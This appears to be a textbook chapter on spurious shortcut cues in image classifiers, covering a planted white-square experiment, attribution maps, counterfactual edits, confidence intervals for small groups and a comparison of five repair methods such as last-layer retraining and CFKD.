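Birchfield (2026) gives a small example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*. He trained a convolutional network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 small colour photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. He then trained a second network on the same photographs after adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile image. The table gives both networks' accuracy on test images.

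| Network | Test images without the square | Marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Shortcut | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield doesn't specify whether the marked test set has the square on every image or only on automobiles. The 98.0 per cent makes sense only if the cats have no square. If they had one, a network that uses the square to identify automobiles would misclassify most of the cats and score about 50 per cent overall.

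The cats are therefore the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the automobiles. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the shortcut network's 35-point change overall is a 70-point change on automobiles. Its average of 98 per cent means that it gets at least 96 per cent of the cats right. To average 63 per cent on unmarked images, it must then recognise only 26 to 30 per cent of the automobiles, so it mistakes most automobiles without a square for cats. Adding the square to automobiles lowers the normal network's accuracy on them by 6 points.

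This covers most of the procedure. Birchfield changed only the square, and the normal network shows what happens when the training data lacks the correlation. But the published figures don't include cats with a square, which would show whether the square can change how the network classifies a cat. Putting the white square in another corner would also be a useful control, to check whether the shortcut network responds to it only in its usual place.

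Birchfield says in his preface that an AI model wrote the book from course notes that were also AI-written, so it would be sensible to rerun the code before relying on the exact figures. A 70-point change is unlikely to be due to chance, but it's hard to say whether chance explains the normal network's 6-point loss without knowing the size of the test set.

He also counted how often the brightest point of an attribution map fell inside the square's 25 pixels. For the normal network it never did, even on images with the square. For the shortcut network, it fell there on every image with the square when he used Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, and on 96 per cent of them when he used plain pixel gradients. On images without the square, it still fell there 92 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 56 per cent with pixel gradients.

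A user who had never seen the square would therefore have seen heatmaps that highlighted an empty corner. This is more encouraging than Adebayo and colleagues' results for the hospital tag, perhaps because the square was always in the same place. A similarity map of the training images would probably have raised no suspicion, because every automobile image had the square.

### Edits that make an image unfamiliar

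Cutting a hand out of a photograph of a fish leaves a hole, and the classifier was not trained on images of fish with holes beside them. Delzer and Bender note that networks behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data. Tiny changes that look like random noise can even reverse an answer without affecting any property people would recognise. A control edit helps only if it looks about as unnatural as the edit to the cue.

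*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes an image until the classifier gives a different answer. The program uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to try to keep the edited image realistic. Nobody has to specify the cue, but a person compares the original and edited images and decides whether the intended property has changed.

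Delzer and Bender show how this works on celebrity portraits in which a bold watermark is correlated with smiling. To change the classifier's label from "not smiling" to "smiling", the program gave one person a smile, but in another portrait it left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder. The second result, a false counterfactual, is evidence that the classifier uses the watermark. To make such results easier to interpret, the program is designed to change only one property at a time, and it must change a different one when it edits the same image again.

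The generator also has weaknesses. In Delzer and Bender's study, it was trained on the same biased images as the classifier, so it had very few examples of the rare combinations it had to generate. It might also change two properties together because they usually occur together.

### Cues that nobody can cut out

A hospital's staining affects every pixel of a tissue image, and lighting affects a whole photograph. Attribution maps can miss such cues too, so one alternative is to look for the cue as a direction in the latent space. Delzer and Bender describe a way to calculate it from images of a single class:

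*v* = covariance of the feature vectors with the cue label / variance of the cue label

For a cue that is either present or absent, this is simply the average feature vector with the cue minus the average without it. The images have to come from one class, because otherwise *v* would also contain the difference between the classes. We can then calculate how fast the class score changes as a feature vector moves along *v*. In the last hidden layer the calculation is short:

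sensitivity = *w* · *v*

where *w* contains the output weights for the class. For apples that differ only in their trays, *v* is (0, 1). The sensitivity is 0 for classifier A and 3 for classifier B, so this test distinguishes two classifiers that have the same map. Anders and colleagues use such directions to check whether a network is sensitive to cues they found with SpRAy.

Computing *v* doesn't require edited images, but *v* also includes everything else that correlates with the cue within the class. If one hospital treats older patients, the direction for its staining also contains some information about age. Scanning the same slides at both hospitals would isolate the effect of the scanners, but not the effect of the staining.

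### Groups too small to measure

Comparing accuracy inside each class requires images of the rare combinations, such as healthy patients with a token. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images, which they used to choose settings. Suppose a classifier gets both validation images right. A classifier with a true accuracy of *p* does this with probability *p*². The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the accuracy at which it would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

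*p*² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.16

The interval runs from 16 to 100 per cent, which says almost nothing. Six right answers out of eight give an interval from about 35 to 97 per cent. For larger groups, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / *n*)

The smallest group in the test set for blond hair had 165 people. For a group that size, an accuracy of 38.2 per cent (63 right answers) has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 31 to 46 per cent. Estimating an accuracy near 50 per cent to within 5 points takes about 385 images.

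Editing images avoids some of this problem because the researcher compares each image with an altered version of itself. A researcher with only two X-rays of healthy patients that contain a token can still paste the token into a thousand that don't.

### The same test for word vectors

With word vectors, one can remove a direction, such as the one for gender or frequency, or change the training text and train the vectors again, for example after deleting sentences until "he" and "she" are equally common. One then measures performance on a task, such as judging film reviews or sorting job applications.

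These tests also need controls. If removing the gender direction changes the answers, one should also remove an unrelated direction along which the vectors vary about as much. A test that removes sentences from the training text should be compared with one that removes the same number of random sentences. Training starts from random positions, so each version of the text needs several training runs.

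Where possible, the program that uses the vectors should stay unchanged when a direction is removed from them. If its answers then change, it was using something along that direction. Retraining the program, as in Kim and colleagues' X-ray tests, would show only whether it can work without that direction.

### Retraining only the last layer

A successful repair can also help show what a classifier used. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed one of the simplest repairs in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It keeps the network's feature vectors and retrains only the output layer, on a small set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. According to Delzer and Bender, retraining on a set one quarter the size of the original training data was enough to match methods that need more resources.

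If retraining the output layer works, the feature vectors must already have encoded the intended property, because retraining that layer doesn't change them. The old output layer weighted the cue too heavily. Fruit classifier B, for example, would stop relying on the tray if only its output weights and constant were replaced with classifier A's. To check that the balance of the new data caused the improvement, one can also retrain the output layer on an equally small set that keeps the old correlation.

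A classifier can still rely on the cue after a repair has raised its accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer re-training on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. The edits are therefore worth repeating after a repair.

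A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the feature vectors may not encode the intended property, or the retraining may have used too few images for the classifier to learn it.

### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared last-layer retraining with four other repairs, using the same networks with planted or natural shortcuts on which they tested SpRAy.

- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
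- P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from the vectors in one layer, much as projection removes gender from word vectors. It then sets every image to the average value of images without the cue along that direction.
- RR-ClArC leaves the vectors in place but retrains the network with a penalty proportional to the square of its sensitivity to the cue.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates edited images like the portrait with the bolder watermark. A teacher picks out the false counterfactuals, which go into the training data with their original label. The output layer then trains on the enlarged set.

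All the methods except CFKD need labels for the cue. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. Where there are two figures, the first comes from true labels and the second from labels that Delzer and Bender obtained with SpRAy. Where a method that needs labels has only one figure, SpRAy gave no usable labels.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
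|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
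| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. It can also work when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation, because it creates them. But on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, average accuracy didn't improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

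The comparison also gives CFKD an important advantage, because its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which the other methods never had access to. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, who would have to judge about 4,000 edited images for a dataset of 1,000. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Last-layer retraining, by contrast, was tested under unfavourable conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data. For most datasets this left 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there were hardly any errors to learn from. Follicles had 372 images, the network initially classified 81.6 per cent of them correctly, and the method gained 10 points.

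Delzer and Bender also suggest that the results on Squares were poor because simple properties such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because in their own tests CFKD also retrained only the last layer, yet it raised accuracy on the symmetric version from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent. The network's feature vectors must therefore have encoded the brightness of the small square, even though the original classifier almost completely ignored it.

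Repairs were generally less effective with labels from SpRAy than with true labels. On the five datasets that have both kinds of label, last-layer retraining gained an average of 5.9 points with true labels and 2.0 with SpRAy labels. RR-ClArC gained 15.4 points with true labels and 12.1 with SpRAy labels, but on Follicles it did worse with SpRAy labels than no repair did.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On the symmetric version of Squares, RR-ClArC did 7.2 points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although only about three of the 1,000 labels differed. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for the label-based repairs by their average accuracy on validation images. The smallest groups have only two images each, so a single changed answer in one of them moves that average by 12.5 points, more than many of the gains in the table.
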